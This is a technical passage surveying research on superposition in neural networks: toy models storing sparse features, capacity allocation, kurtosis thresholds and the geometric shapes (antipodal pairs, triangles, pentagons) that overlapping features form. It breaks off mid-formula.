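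ReLU isn't the only function that allows superposition. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analyze readouts that raise each value to an odd power a, such as the cube, with feature values that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Cubing turns a false signal of 0.1 into 0.001 and leaves a true signal of 1 unchanged. A linear readout, or one without overlap, reduces the loss by an amount of order pm. With a power function, overlap and sufficiently rare features, the reduction is of order pmᵃ, which is much larger. The power function shrinks small interference of either sign, so superposition can help even when the readout doesn't remove negative values.

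*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) proves a related result for data compressed to single bits. A shallow autoencoder trained by gradient descent on sparse Gaussian data performs no better than it would on data without sparsity, but adding a denoising function provably lowers the loss.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has one hidden dimension. It stores the features as an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], so h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU readout returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. The table uses p = 0.05.

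| Active features | Probability | h | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The readout is exact unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². The two features then cancel, and the network can't distinguish them from an empty input. This gives an error of 1 for each feature, so the expected total error is 2p², or 0.005. Representing only the first feature and always reading the second as 0 gives an expected error of p, or 0.05, which is ten times as much. In this comparison, storing both features has the lower expected error whenever p is below 1/2.

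Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly overstates the dedicated dimension's error, because the bias can output the dropped feature's average, which is a better guess than 0. The error is then p(1 − p), or 0.0475, and the pair does better only when p is below 1/3. The correction hardly matters for rare features.

Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the share of its variance that the ReLU readout recovers is

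R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.05 this is 0.947, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The best linear readout of the same stored number h has R² = 1/2 at every p, because only half of h's variance of 2σ² comes from the feature being estimated. The best linear estimate of the first feature is p + h/2, and of the second p − h/2. When only the first is active, these are 0.55 and −0.45 at p = 0.05, far from the correct 1 and 0. The total error is σ², which equals the bound σ²(n − m) for n = 2 and m = 1. A linear probe, which tests for a feature by fitting a linear map to a network's activations, could therefore score poorly on a feature that a ReLU reads almost perfectly from the same activations.

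### What the trained networks stored

In their first experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with n = 20, m = 5 and Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ at activation probabilities from 1 to 0.001. The linear network always stored the five most important features, each at right angles to the others. The ReLU network did the same when features were always active.

As the features became rarer, the ReLU network stored more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in antipodal pairs, while the most important kept their own. At the lowest probabilities, every feature was in superposition, some overlaps were positive, and the biases had turned negative, as expected from the one-active term. Larger networks, with n = 80 and m = 20, behaved in essentially the same way.

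An even smaller network, with five features in two dimensions, stored only the two most important when features were dense. When each feature was active 20% of the time, it stored four as two antipodal pairs and dropped the least important. At 10%, it stored all five in a pentagon, one of several regular shapes that overlapping features form.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained a much larger version of the ReLU model, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. At every width they tried, the network stored more features than it had dimensions. But in narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with lengths near zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width m grew, the near-zero group shrank until the network stored every feature.

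In their explanation, an unstored feature adds loss proportional to p, whatever the width. A stored feature adds loss roughly proportional to p² and inversely proportional to m, because extra dimensions allow smaller overlaps. Storing every feature becomes worthwhile once m is on the order of k·log(n/k), where k is the average number of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a closely related limit in a separate proof for on/off features. With well-spread directions and a suitable bias, the ReLU readout recovers exactly which features are active, with high probability, as long as their average number is at most of order m/log n.

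### The phase diagrams

In the 20-feature experiment many features compete at once, so it is hard to see what determines how the network treats any one of them. Elhage and colleagues therefore returned to two features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first at 1 and varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The map has three regions, in which the network ignores the second feature, stores it in superposition, or uses the whole dimension for it.

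They compared this map with a theoretical one, made by calculating the loss of three natural solutions and marking the lowest. Without a bias, the calculation is short:

| Weights | What the network stores | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | The first feature only | I·p/3 |
| [0, 1] | The second feature only | p/3 |
| [1, −1] | Both, as an antipodal pair | (1 + I)·p²/6 |

The 1/3 is the average square of a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the last row, when both features are active, they partly cancel, and each readout misses by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. The pair has the lowest loss when p is below both 2I/(1 + I) and 2/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, p must be below about 0.18. If they are equally important, the pair beats the other two candidates at every p below 1, and all three losses are equal at p = 1.

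The weights jump from one solution to another at these boundaries because the solutions' loss curves cross there and a different one becomes the lowest. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, the physics term for transitions such as melting. The trained networks showed the same three regions, with a blurred area around the point where they meet.

For three features in two dimensions, "Toy Models of Superposition" varies the importance I of the third feature, keeps the other two at importance 1, and compares four solutions. The network can drop the third feature, drop one of the others, have the third share a dimension with one of the others, or have the other two share a dimension and give the third its own. If the third feature is more important than the others, it gets its own dimension and the other two share one whenever p, the probability that a feature is active,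 is below 1. If it is less important, it shares a dimension with one of the others when p is below 2I/(1 + I), and otherwise the network drops it.

Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, in which all three features are spread around the circle. When features are rare and equally important, that arrangement has a loss of about 3p²/8, compared with p²/3 when two features share one dimension and the third has its own, so the omission matters little in that case.

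The choice of candidates does matter for two features. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, calculated the exact loss for every pair of weights in the bias-free model. When both features are important and often active, he found a further regime, which he called the "confused feature" regime, in which the two weights are nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each. The network stores the sum of the two features and returns their average for both.

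This can beat the three original candidates. At equal importance, its total error is half the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which equals σ², or p/3 − p²/4. This is lower than the loss of the pair [1, −1] once p exceeds 4/7. When the features are always active, it is 1/12, while each of the original candidates has a loss of 1/3. The stored sum is never negative, so the ReLU never removes anything and the readout is in effect linear. Its error is exactly the linear bound σ²(n − m). The features therefore overlap without useful superposition, since each is recovered with an R² of only 1/2. This regime also depends on the missing bias. With a bias, the network would do equally well by storing one feature and outputting the average of the other.

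McGrath also found that the best weights often differ somewhat from the round numbers in the candidates, and that they move smoothly as p changes, which explains the blurred area in the trained map. For example, at equal importance and p = 0.5, the best antipodal weights have a squared length of 1.1 instead of 1. But the change from the antipodal pair to the confused regime is abrupt. For some settings the loss has two minima, and the lower one can be much harder to reach by training, so a trained map can differ from the true optimum.

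Shi and colleagues draw a similar caution from this. The trained diagrams show the solutions that training reached, and the theoretical ones compare a few selected solutions, so neither establishes the best possible solution at each point. The experimental results are reliable, since McGrath and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, both reproduced the diagrams. Sachan also reported that the diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions.

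## October 2022: which features get a whole dimension and which share one

The September phase diagrams compared a few candidate solutions for two or three features, but gave no rule for how a layer should divide its dimensions among many. A month later, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), a group from Redwood Research and the Flatiron Institute, proposed one in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They treated a layer's dimensions as a fixed total and asked how the network with the lowest loss would divide it among features. They solved the problem exactly for a network with a quadratic activation function, then compared that function with ReLU and GELU.

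### Capacity

The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The sum includes j = i, so the denominator is ‖wᵢ‖⁴ plus the squared overlaps with all the other features. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. Overlap lowers capacity towards 0, and a feature that the network doesn't store has capacity 0 by convention. In the colour example, where each direction has length 1 and every overlap is −1/2, each colour has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity a month earlier in a slightly different form and called it feature dimensionality.

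The three colours' capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed m. To see why, let gᵢ be column i of WᵀW. Its i-th entry is ‖wᵢ‖², and its squared length is the denominator above, so Cᵢ is the square of that entry divided by ‖gᵢ‖². Because WᵀW has rank at most m, its columns span a subspace of at most m dimensions. Let P be the matrix that projects orthogonally onto this subspace. P leaves gᵢ unchanged, so the i-th entry of gᵢ is its inner product with column i of P, which is at most ‖gᵢ‖ times the length of that column. That column's squared length is Pᵢᵢ, so Cᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ. The entries Pᵢᵢ add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

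A layer can also waste capacity. Two features stored at equal length and 45 degrees apart in two dimensions have capacity 2/3 each, so together they use only 4/3 of the 2 available. Trained networks seem to avoid this. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues observed that their ReLU toy models used nearly all the available capacity.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between xᵢ and its linear readout wᵢ·h. Capacity therefore measures how well a linear readout recovers a feature, and a ReLU can do much better. Each feature in an antipodal pair has capacity 1/2, which matches the linear R² of 1/2 found earlier, although a ReLU recovers rare features from the same pair almost perfectly. The two features in McGrath's "confused" regime also have capacity 1/2 each, but there the ReLU returns only their average.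 Capacity is the same in both cases because it squares the overlaps, which discards their sign. Shi and colleagues treat it as a description of the feature directions, not of how accurate a particular readout is.

Too little training can also distort measured capacities. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the storage experiment with 20 dimensions and 20 to 160 equally important features. It counts a feature as dedicated if its capacity exceeds 0.9 and as shared if its capacity is between 0.1 and 0.9. Below 0.1, it uses the length of the feature direction to separate dropped features from thinly spread ones. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension, but the first run classified about 8% of features as shared at p = 0.05 and about 82% at p = 0.01 because the networks hadn't trained for long enough.

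### Dividing the budget

Suppose two identical features compete for one dimension. Splitting it evenly is best if the first half of a dimension lowers a feature's loss by more than the second half does. If the second half lowers the loss by more, one feature should get the whole dimension.

The general rule uses the marginal gain of a feature, −∂L/∂Cᵢ, which is the amount by which a little more capacity would lower the loss. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity never raises the loss, so the best network spends the whole budget. They also assume that some weight matrix achieves every division in which each capacity is between 0 and 1 and the total is at most m. At the optimum there is then a threshold μ such that

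- a feature with capacity strictly between 0 and 1 has a marginal gain of exactly μ,
- a feature with a whole dimension has a marginal gain of at least μ,
- a dropped feature has a marginal gain of at most μ.

If two sharing features had different marginal gains, moving some capacity from the lower to the higher would reduce the loss.

With diminishing returns, a feature's marginal gain falls as its capacity grows, so features of similar importance can settle at fractional capacities where their marginal gains are equal. With increasing returns, that balance is unstable. Moving a little capacity from one feature to another raises the second's marginal gain and lowers the first's, so moving more reduces the loss further, until the first has no capacity left or the second has a whole dimension. The capacity budget m is a whole number, so the process ends with m features that have a dimension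 each and n − m that have none.

None of this depends on the particular formula for capacity. Scherlis and colleagues also tried defining capacity as Pᵢᵢ, which always sums to the rank of W across features, and got essentially the same results for their quadratic model.

### A network that computes squares

To find out which kind of returns a network has, Scherlis and colleagues needed a loss simple enough to calculate. They chose a computation model with one output. Its target is a weighted sum of squares,

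y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²,

and each of its m neurons squares a linear combination of the inputs. The network adds up the neurons' outputs and a bias:

y′ = ‖Wx‖² + b.

The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With n neurons the task would be easy, since neuron i could compute vᵢxᵢ² on its own. With fewer, neurons must share. A neuron that handles two equally important features can compute

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂,

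which has the two squares it needs and a product that it doesn't. The product is zero unless both features are active.

Scherlis and colleagues call vᵢ the importance of feature i, although it is a coefficient in the target and not a weight in the loss. This network has no privileged basis despite its activation function, because rotating the neurons leaves ‖Wx‖² unchanged. Its results therefore describe what share of a dimension each feature gets, but they don't determine which neurons are dedicated to a single feature.

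The network's error on an input is

Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ) xᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xᵢxⱼ + b.

The best bias cancels the average, so the expected loss is the variance of the remaining terms. The squares and products are all uncorrelated with each other. Each product xᵢxⱼ has variance 1, and each square has variance κ − 1, where κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴. For a normal distribution κ is 3, and it is higher for variables that are usually near zero and occasionally large. Adding the variances gives

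L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum measures how far the network is from the true correlations between the output and each square. The second measures what Scherlis and colleagues call hallucinated correlations, between the network's output and products that don't affect the target. The kurtosis κ multiplies only the first sum. It is large for rare features, so an error in a feature's own square matters much more than a hallucinated correlation.

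Now write ℓᵢ for ‖wᵢ‖². The definition of capacity implies that the squared overlaps of feature i with the others add up to ℓᵢ²/Cᵢ − ℓᵢ², so

L = Σᵢ [ (κ − 1)(ℓᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2ℓᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1) ].

Interference normally ties every feature to every other, but here the loss splits into one term per feature, and the capacities account for all the interaction. For a given capacity, the best squared length is

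ℓᵢ = (κ − 1)vᵢCᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2).

With this length, the loss from feature i and its marginal gain are

loss = (κ − 1)vᵢ² · 2(1 − Cᵢ) / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

gain = 2(κ − 1)²vᵢ² / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)².

The threshold is at κ = 3 because capacity enters the gain only through (κ − 3)Cᵢ. If κ is above 3, the gain's denominator grows with capacity, so returns diminish and features can share dimensions. If κ is below 3, returns increase, and the m most important features each get their own dimension. If κ is exactly 3, the gain is constant, so every way of dividing the whole capacity budget among equally important features is equally good.

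### From kurtosis to sparsity

If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. The table shows how much of a feature's loss remains when the feature has half a dimension.

| p | κ | Loss remaining at capacity 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 11% |

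When each feature is active with probability p = 0.1, giving a feature half a dimension removes 89% of its loss, so two equally important features do far better by sharing a dimension than by leaving one out. When features are always active, dropping one is better, because sharing leaves 71% of the loss on each, or 142% of one feature's loss in total, compared with 100% for dropping one.

The value 0.6 depends on the distribution of the active values. In general, κ is the kurtosis of the active values divided by p. If the active values are always +1 or −1, their kurtosis is 1 and sharing begins below p = 1/3. If they are normally distributed, sharing occurs at any p below 1. Features with a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Laplace distribution (kurtosis 6), should share dimensions even if they are always active. In this model, sparsity matters because it raises the kurtosis, and anything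 else that raises it has the same effect.

### Six features in three dimensions

Features that share must have equal marginal gains, and in the quadratic model this means that the ratio ℓᵢ/Cᵢ is the same for all of them. Call this ratio r. Solving for capacity gives

Cᵢ = ((κ − 1)vᵢ/r − 2) / (κ − 3),

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The value of r is whatever makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets a whole dimension if vᵢ is at least r, and the network drops it if vᵢ is at most 2r/(κ − 1).

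Take n = 6, m = 3 and p = 0.1, so that κ = 18. Five features have importance 1, and the importance V of the first varies. While all six share, the condition that the capacities add up to 3 gives r = 17(5 + V)/57, and the first feature's capacity is

C₁ = 3.8V/(5 + V) − 2/15.

This reaches 1 at V = 2.125 and 0 at V = 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Importance of the first feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the others |
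|---|---|---|
| 0.18 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 2.125 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

The range of importances over which the first feature shares depends on how rare the features are.

| p | κ | Dropped below | Whole dimension above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

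As features become very rare, capacity becomes proportional to importance. The lower boundary approaches zero, so the network drops almost no features, but the upper boundary approaches (n − 1)/(m − 1) = 2.5. In this model, a feature 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension however rare the features are.

When p is above 0.6, the first feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as its importance passes 1, but when p is below 0.6, the capacity rises continuously. Scherlis and colleagues compare the point where the jump disappears to a critical point in physics, where a line of abrupt transitions ends.

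Scherlis and colleagues first calculated the best capacities and lengths, then checked whether any weight matrix could have them. They prove that for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to m, there is a matrix whose squared lengths are proportional to the capacities. The optimum needs this proportionality for features that share dimensions, while features with whole dimensions can have any length. Networks trained on the task with six features and three neurons produced a map like the calculated one.

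### Quadratic, ReLU and GELU

Scherlis and colleagues then trained the computation model and Elhage and colleagues' storage model, each with three activation functions. In the computation model, they changed the function in the target and the neurons together, so a ReLU network had to compute a weighted sum of ReLUs. In the storage model, they changed the function only in the readout, and the target was always the original features. They embedded six features in three dimensions and, separately, in five, and again mapped the capacity of one feature against its importance and the sparsity of the features.

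The computation model's maps had the same general shape with all three functions. When features were often active, a feature's capacity jumped from 0 to 1 as its importance grew, but features of intermediate importance shared dimensions when activity was rare. The storage model differed in several ways.

| | Computation model | Storage model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity within the shared region | Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | Stays near 1/2 over a large area |
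| Width of the shared region | Narrower | Wider |
| A feature far more important than the rest, six features in three dimensions | Gets a whole dimension | Can still share |
| The same feature, six features in five dimensions | Gets a whole dimension | Gets a whole dimension |

The plateau near 1/2 presumably comes from antipodal pairs, in which each feature has capacity 1/2 regardless of its importance. In the computation model, the features that share dimensions instead overlap in one large group, where capacity can vary continuously.

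The September loss calculations suggest why a very important feature would stay in a pair. In three dimensions, three antipodal pairs hold all six features at a loss proportional to p². Giving the important feature its own dimension would leave two dimensions for the other five, which could form a pentagon, but with a loss proportional to p. At p = 0.01, using the earlier figure of 0.016 for the error on one feature in a pentagon, the three pairs have the lower loss unless the important feature is several dozen times as important as the others. With five dimensions, the network can pair two of the less important features and give every other feature its own dimension, so making the important one share has no benefit.

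The quadratic computation model has a limit of 2.46 at the same p. This isn't directly comparable to the storage model's limit of several dozen, because dropping a feature from the quadratic model increases the loss in proportion to vᵢ², whereas importance in the storage model multiplies the loss directly. Squaring 2.46 gives about 6, which is still far below several dozen.

The plateau and the wider shared region thus distinguish the storage model from the computation model, and the task explains them better than the activation function does. But the two models also differ in where the activation function acts and in how the loss is computed. The storage model's loss squares the error on each feature separately, whereas the computation model adds all the neurons' outputs into one number before the loss compares it with the target.

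The experiment shows less about the activation function. Scherlis and colleagues say only that some aspects of the maps seem to depend on the function, the model or both, and they don't rank the functions by how much sharing each one causes. Sachan commented earlier that the storage diagrams look quite different with other functions, which suggests a larger effect on storage. In the computation model, changing the function also changes the target, so the maps can't show what happens when networks with different functions compute the same target.

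### Where the quadratic results stop applying

The kurtosis threshold of 3 doesn't carry over to a ReLU readout. In the earlier example of two on/off features in one dimension, the antipodal pair had a lower loss than a dedicated dimension whenever p was below 1/3. At p = 0.3, sharing is therefore better, even though an on/off feature's kurtosis around its mean is only about 1.8. Shi and colleagues also caution that the threshold is specific to the quadratic loss, and that anyone applying it elsewhere must first specify the moment, the centering of the data and the objective.

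Identical features also behave differently in the two models. In the quadratic network with κ above 3, n equally important features get a capacity of m/n each, however few dimensions there are. The narrow ReLU storage networks of Guo and colleagues dropped some of their identical features. A plausible explanation is that returns to capacity increase at first, since the allocation rule would favour an equal split if they diminished from the start. A feature with very little capacity has a weak signal compared with the interference from the other active features, so a small increase in capacity may not make it readable.

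Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others, with frequency falling as a power of the feature's rank. Scherlis and colleagues had used the same distribution for every feature. Narrow layers tended to store the most frequent features and drop the rare ones, and the lengths of the stored directions varied with frequency. As the frequencies became more unequal, the network needed a wider layer to store every feature, but its loss was lower because the frequent features took up more of the space.

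## 2022 to 2026: the shapes that overlapping features form

The capacities of a layer's features don't determine the angles between their directions. A feature with a capacity of half a dimension may share one dimension with a single feature pointing the opposite way, or it may overlap slightly with dozens of others. In small ReLU storage models, features tend to form small groups shaped like triangles, pentagons and other regular figures, whereas in the quadratic computation model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group.

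### Plateaus and fractions

Elhage and colleagues found the shapes by training ReLU storage models with n = 400 and m = 30 at many levels of sparsity, using features that were independent, equally important and equally rare. A feature's direction has a length of about 1 if the feature is stored and about 0 if it is dropped, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing m by this sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature.

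As features became rarer, the number of dimensions per stored feature fell but levelled off at 1, where the model stored about 30 features, and again at 1/2, where it stored about 60. The plateau at 1/2 covered a wide range of sparsity, and the features there formed antipodal pairs, with one pair per dimension. Doubling the number of hidden dimensions, m, doubled the number of stored features. The number of input features, n, made no difference as long as it was much larger than m.

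The capacities of individual features also clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a different shape. When k directions of equal length are spread evenly through d dimensions, each has a capacity of d/k.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each | Overlaps between unit directions | Features that can be active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 | 3 |
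| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.50 | 2 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31, −0.81 | 1 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.33, 0.14, −0.33, −0.80 | 1 |

The last column applies an exact test from Ivanitskiy and colleagues for on/off features. With a suitable bias, the ReLU readout identifies every set of up to k active features if each feature's k largest positive overlaps, plus the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, add up to less than its squared length. Otherwise, k active features could raise an inactive feature's readout as high as an active one's. In a layer made of several perpendicular groups, the limit on active features applies to each group separately.

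### The triangle

Take three unit directions 120 degrees apart, as in the colour example, with on/off features and no bias. The table uses p = 0.05.

| Active features | Probability | Inner products with h | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.135 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.007 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
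| All three | 0.0001 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The readout recovers a single active feature exactly, because both false signals are negative. When two are active, it identifies them but halves their values. When all three are active, they cancel, so h = 0 and no readout can distinguish them from an empty input.

Adding the same amount to all three features never changes h, so the network stores the differences between the features and discards the direction (1, 1, 1) in feature space. It has to discard one direction because h has only two dimensions and can't hold three independent values. Elhage and colleagues argue that (1, 1, 1) is the best one to discard when features are identical and sparse, since all three features must be active at once to produce an input along it.

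The expected error of the triangle is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, or 0.0039 at p = 0.05. Pairing two of the features and giving the third its own dimension has an expected error of 2p², or 0.005. In the earlier comparison, which used values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the triangle had the higher error, so the best shape also depends on the distribution of feature values.

### Why the groups are small

Suppose some features have directions of length 1, the rest have length 0, and there is no bias. The loss on inputs with one active feature then varies only through the interference term, the sum of ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all pairs. Minimizing this term means spreading points over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare this with the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere settle when they repel one another. Electrons repel at every distance, but two feature directions interfere only when the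 angle between them is below 90 degrees.

In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid repulsion altogether, meaning that no two have a positive overlap. Subtracting the component along one chosen direction from each of the others never raises the overlaps among them, so these stay zero or negative. Only the exact opposite of the chosen direction can vanish in the subtraction. Each step therefore removes one dimension and at most two directions, and repeating it gives the limit of 2m. A set reaches this limit only if every direction has its opposite and different pairs are perpendicular.

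This probably explains the plateau at 1/2. With up to 2m features, the network can avoid all interference on inputs with one active feature. Adding more features creates some positive overlap, which is worthwhile only when features are even rarer. The three shapes with capacities of 1/2 or more have only negative overlaps, while the pentagon and the antiprism have some positive ones.

The sphere comparison also explains why features appeared at 2/3 and 1/2 in the plot but not at 3/5. The Thomson solution for five points is a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below, which has an average capacity of 3/5. But the bipyramid consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair in perpendicular subspaces, so its features have capacities of 2/3 and 1/2. Elhage and colleagues call such a combination a tegum product and suggest that the model may learn it because features in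 different factors never interfere. With 30 antipodal pairs, for example, a feature's readout depends only on itself and its partner, not on the other 58 features.

The effect of the ReLU is clearest with eight features in three dimensions. A cube and a square antiprism both give each feature a capacity of 3/8 and squared overlaps that add up to 5/3, so a readout that penalizes positive and negative overlaps equally wouldn't favor either shape. The squared positive overlaps add up to 0.33 in the cube and 0.26 in the antiprism, so the ReLU favors the antiprism, which is the shape the trained networks formed.

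When features differ, the shapes first distort and then, if the difference is large enough, collapse. Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions at p = 0.05, which gives a regular pentagon, and then changed how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from that feature when it was active more often and toward it when it was active less often. Below some frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped storing the rare feature. Correlations between features also distort the shapes.

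### One large group in the quadratic model

Scherlis and colleagues proved what every weight matrix that uses up its capacity must look like. Its features fall into groups in perpendicular subspaces, and the directions in each group spread evenly through their subspace, meaning that their squared projections onto any axis in it add up to the same number λ. Within a group, ‖wᵢ‖² = λCᵢ. A dedicated feature is a group of one. The theorem allows many small groups or a single large one, and the two options restrict the network differently:

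- In one large group, the capacities can take any values between 0 and 1 that add up to m, but the single λ ties every length to its capacity.
- In small groups, the capacities within each group must add up to a whole number, but each group has its own λ, so the network can set the lengths more freely.

The quadratic loss already makes squared length proportional to capacity for all sharing features, so requiring a single λ adds no restriction. Often the features can also form only a single group. In the earlier example of six features in three dimensions, setting one importance to 0.5 gave that feature a capacity of 0.21 and each of the others 0.56. No smaller subset of these capacities adds up to a whole number, so the features can't split into smaller groups.

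For the ReLU storage model, Scherlis and colleagues suggest that one λ would constrain the lengths more than the loss favors. That can't be the whole reason, because all stored features in the uniform experiment can have equal lengths and equal capacities, which suits one large group. The sign of the overlaps explains the difference better. Suppose that 60 unit directions in 30 dimensions each have a capacity of 1/2. Each feature's squared overlaps with the others then add up to 1, whether the features form pairs or one large group. The quadratic loss depends only on these squares, so it is the same for both arrangements. When one feature is active, a ReLU readout removes all of the interference in the pairs, but only the negative part in the large group.

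Whether features form small groups or one large group matters for interpreting neurons. With small groups, some choice of perpendicular axes makes each neuron respond to only a few features. In antipodal pairs, for example, each axis carries two features that overlap only with each other. With one large group, neurons respond to many features whichever axes are chosen. The storage model has no privileged basis, so even with small groups an analyst would first have to find the right axes.

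### The spectral account

In 2026, Ivanov and colleagues described the same structure through the frame operator F = WWᵀ. The entries of WᵀW show which features overlap, but renumbering the features reorders the matrix's rows and columns. Renumbering does not change F, which is an m × m matrix.

Their theory assumes that the capacities add up to m. In the 3,200 toy models mentioned earlier, the total was close to m but fell slightly short when features were sparse. Those were ReLU storage models with 1,024 identical features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and activation probabilities from 0.01 to 1.

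If the capacities Cᵢ add up to exactly m, every feature direction is an eigenvector of F, meaning that F only stretches it (Fwᵢ = λwᵢ). The earlier proof showed that Cᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ, and the Pᵢᵢ also add up to m, so Cᵢ must equal Pᵢᵢ for every feature. The proof bounded the inner product of Wᵀwᵢ and WᵀF⁻¹wᵢ by the product of their lengths. The two are equal only if the vectors are parallel, which requires Fwᵢ to be a multiple of wᵢ.

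Eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue λ form an eigenspace, and different eigenspaces are perpendicular. Features in different eigenspaces therefore don't interfere, and a feature that lies within one eigenspace has capacity Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²/λ. For unit-length features that form a triangle and an antipodal pair perpendicular to its plane, F multiplies vectors in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and vectors along the pair's axis by 2, so the capacities are 2/3 and 1/2, as before.

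Scherlis and colleagues had already proved much of this in other terms. The spectral version adds a measure of how far each feature spreads over several eigenspaces, and this measure still applies when the capacity budget isn't quite full. For example, if total capacity falls 2% short of m, features with capacity at least 20% below their ceiling Pᵢᵢ can account for at most 10% of the budget.

The theorem doesn't explain why the groups are small. Thirty antipodal pairs of unit length all have λ = 2, so they lie in one 30-dimensional eigenspace, and F is the same as for 60 evenly spread directions in one large group. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that even spreading doesn't determine a shape, except for simplices (the pair, the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional relatives). To tell the other shapes apart, they compare the eigenspaces of the group's part of WᵀW with the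 patterns that each kind of symmetry allows.

### How the shapes arise in training

Ivanov and colleagues also followed M = WᵀW under gradient descent with very small steps, which gives

dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM),

where Φ is a symmetric matrix built from the gradient of the loss with respect to M. Features shift between eigenspaces only when Φ mixes those eigenspaces. For identical features in a sufficiently symmetric shape, Φ has the same symmetries as M and doesn't mix them, so the shifting stops.

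Their paper calls these configurations stable, but the proof shows only that the transfer between eigenspaces is zero in them. It doesn't show that a slightly disturbed network would return to them, and elsewhere the paper presents the persistence of the shapes as a hypothesis.

For two dimensions and inputs with exactly one active feature, Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. With six features, the loss is 0.069 at the pentagon, which leaves one feature out, and 0.048 at the hexagon. During training, the loss often stayed level and then dropped suddenly as the network moved to a more complex configuration. Their measure of complexity is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the hexagon fixes three more parameters and each adds one half.

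Larger models show similar jumps. In a network that ended with all its features in antipodal pairs, Elhage and colleagues saw the capacities of some features jump between values and swap places, and the loss dropped suddenly each time.

### How far this depends on ReLU and on size

The fractions d/k and the separation into eigenspaces hold for any matrix that uses up its capacity, whatever the activation function. The activation function does affect which of these matrices the model learns. ReLU favors small groups because it discards negative interference, and later experiments with other functions in the readout did not find the plateaus. The quadratic network is weaker evidence of this effect because its task also differs.

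Even with ReLU, the shapes seem to belong to small models. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought there was a good chance that they were partly peculiar to the toy model. When Cowsik and colleagues trained models with up to 8,192 features, they tested whether a few large overlaps dominated the interference on any feature, using the ratio

Σ|Mᵢⱼ|³ / (ΣMᵢⱼ²)^(3/2), summed over j ≠ i,

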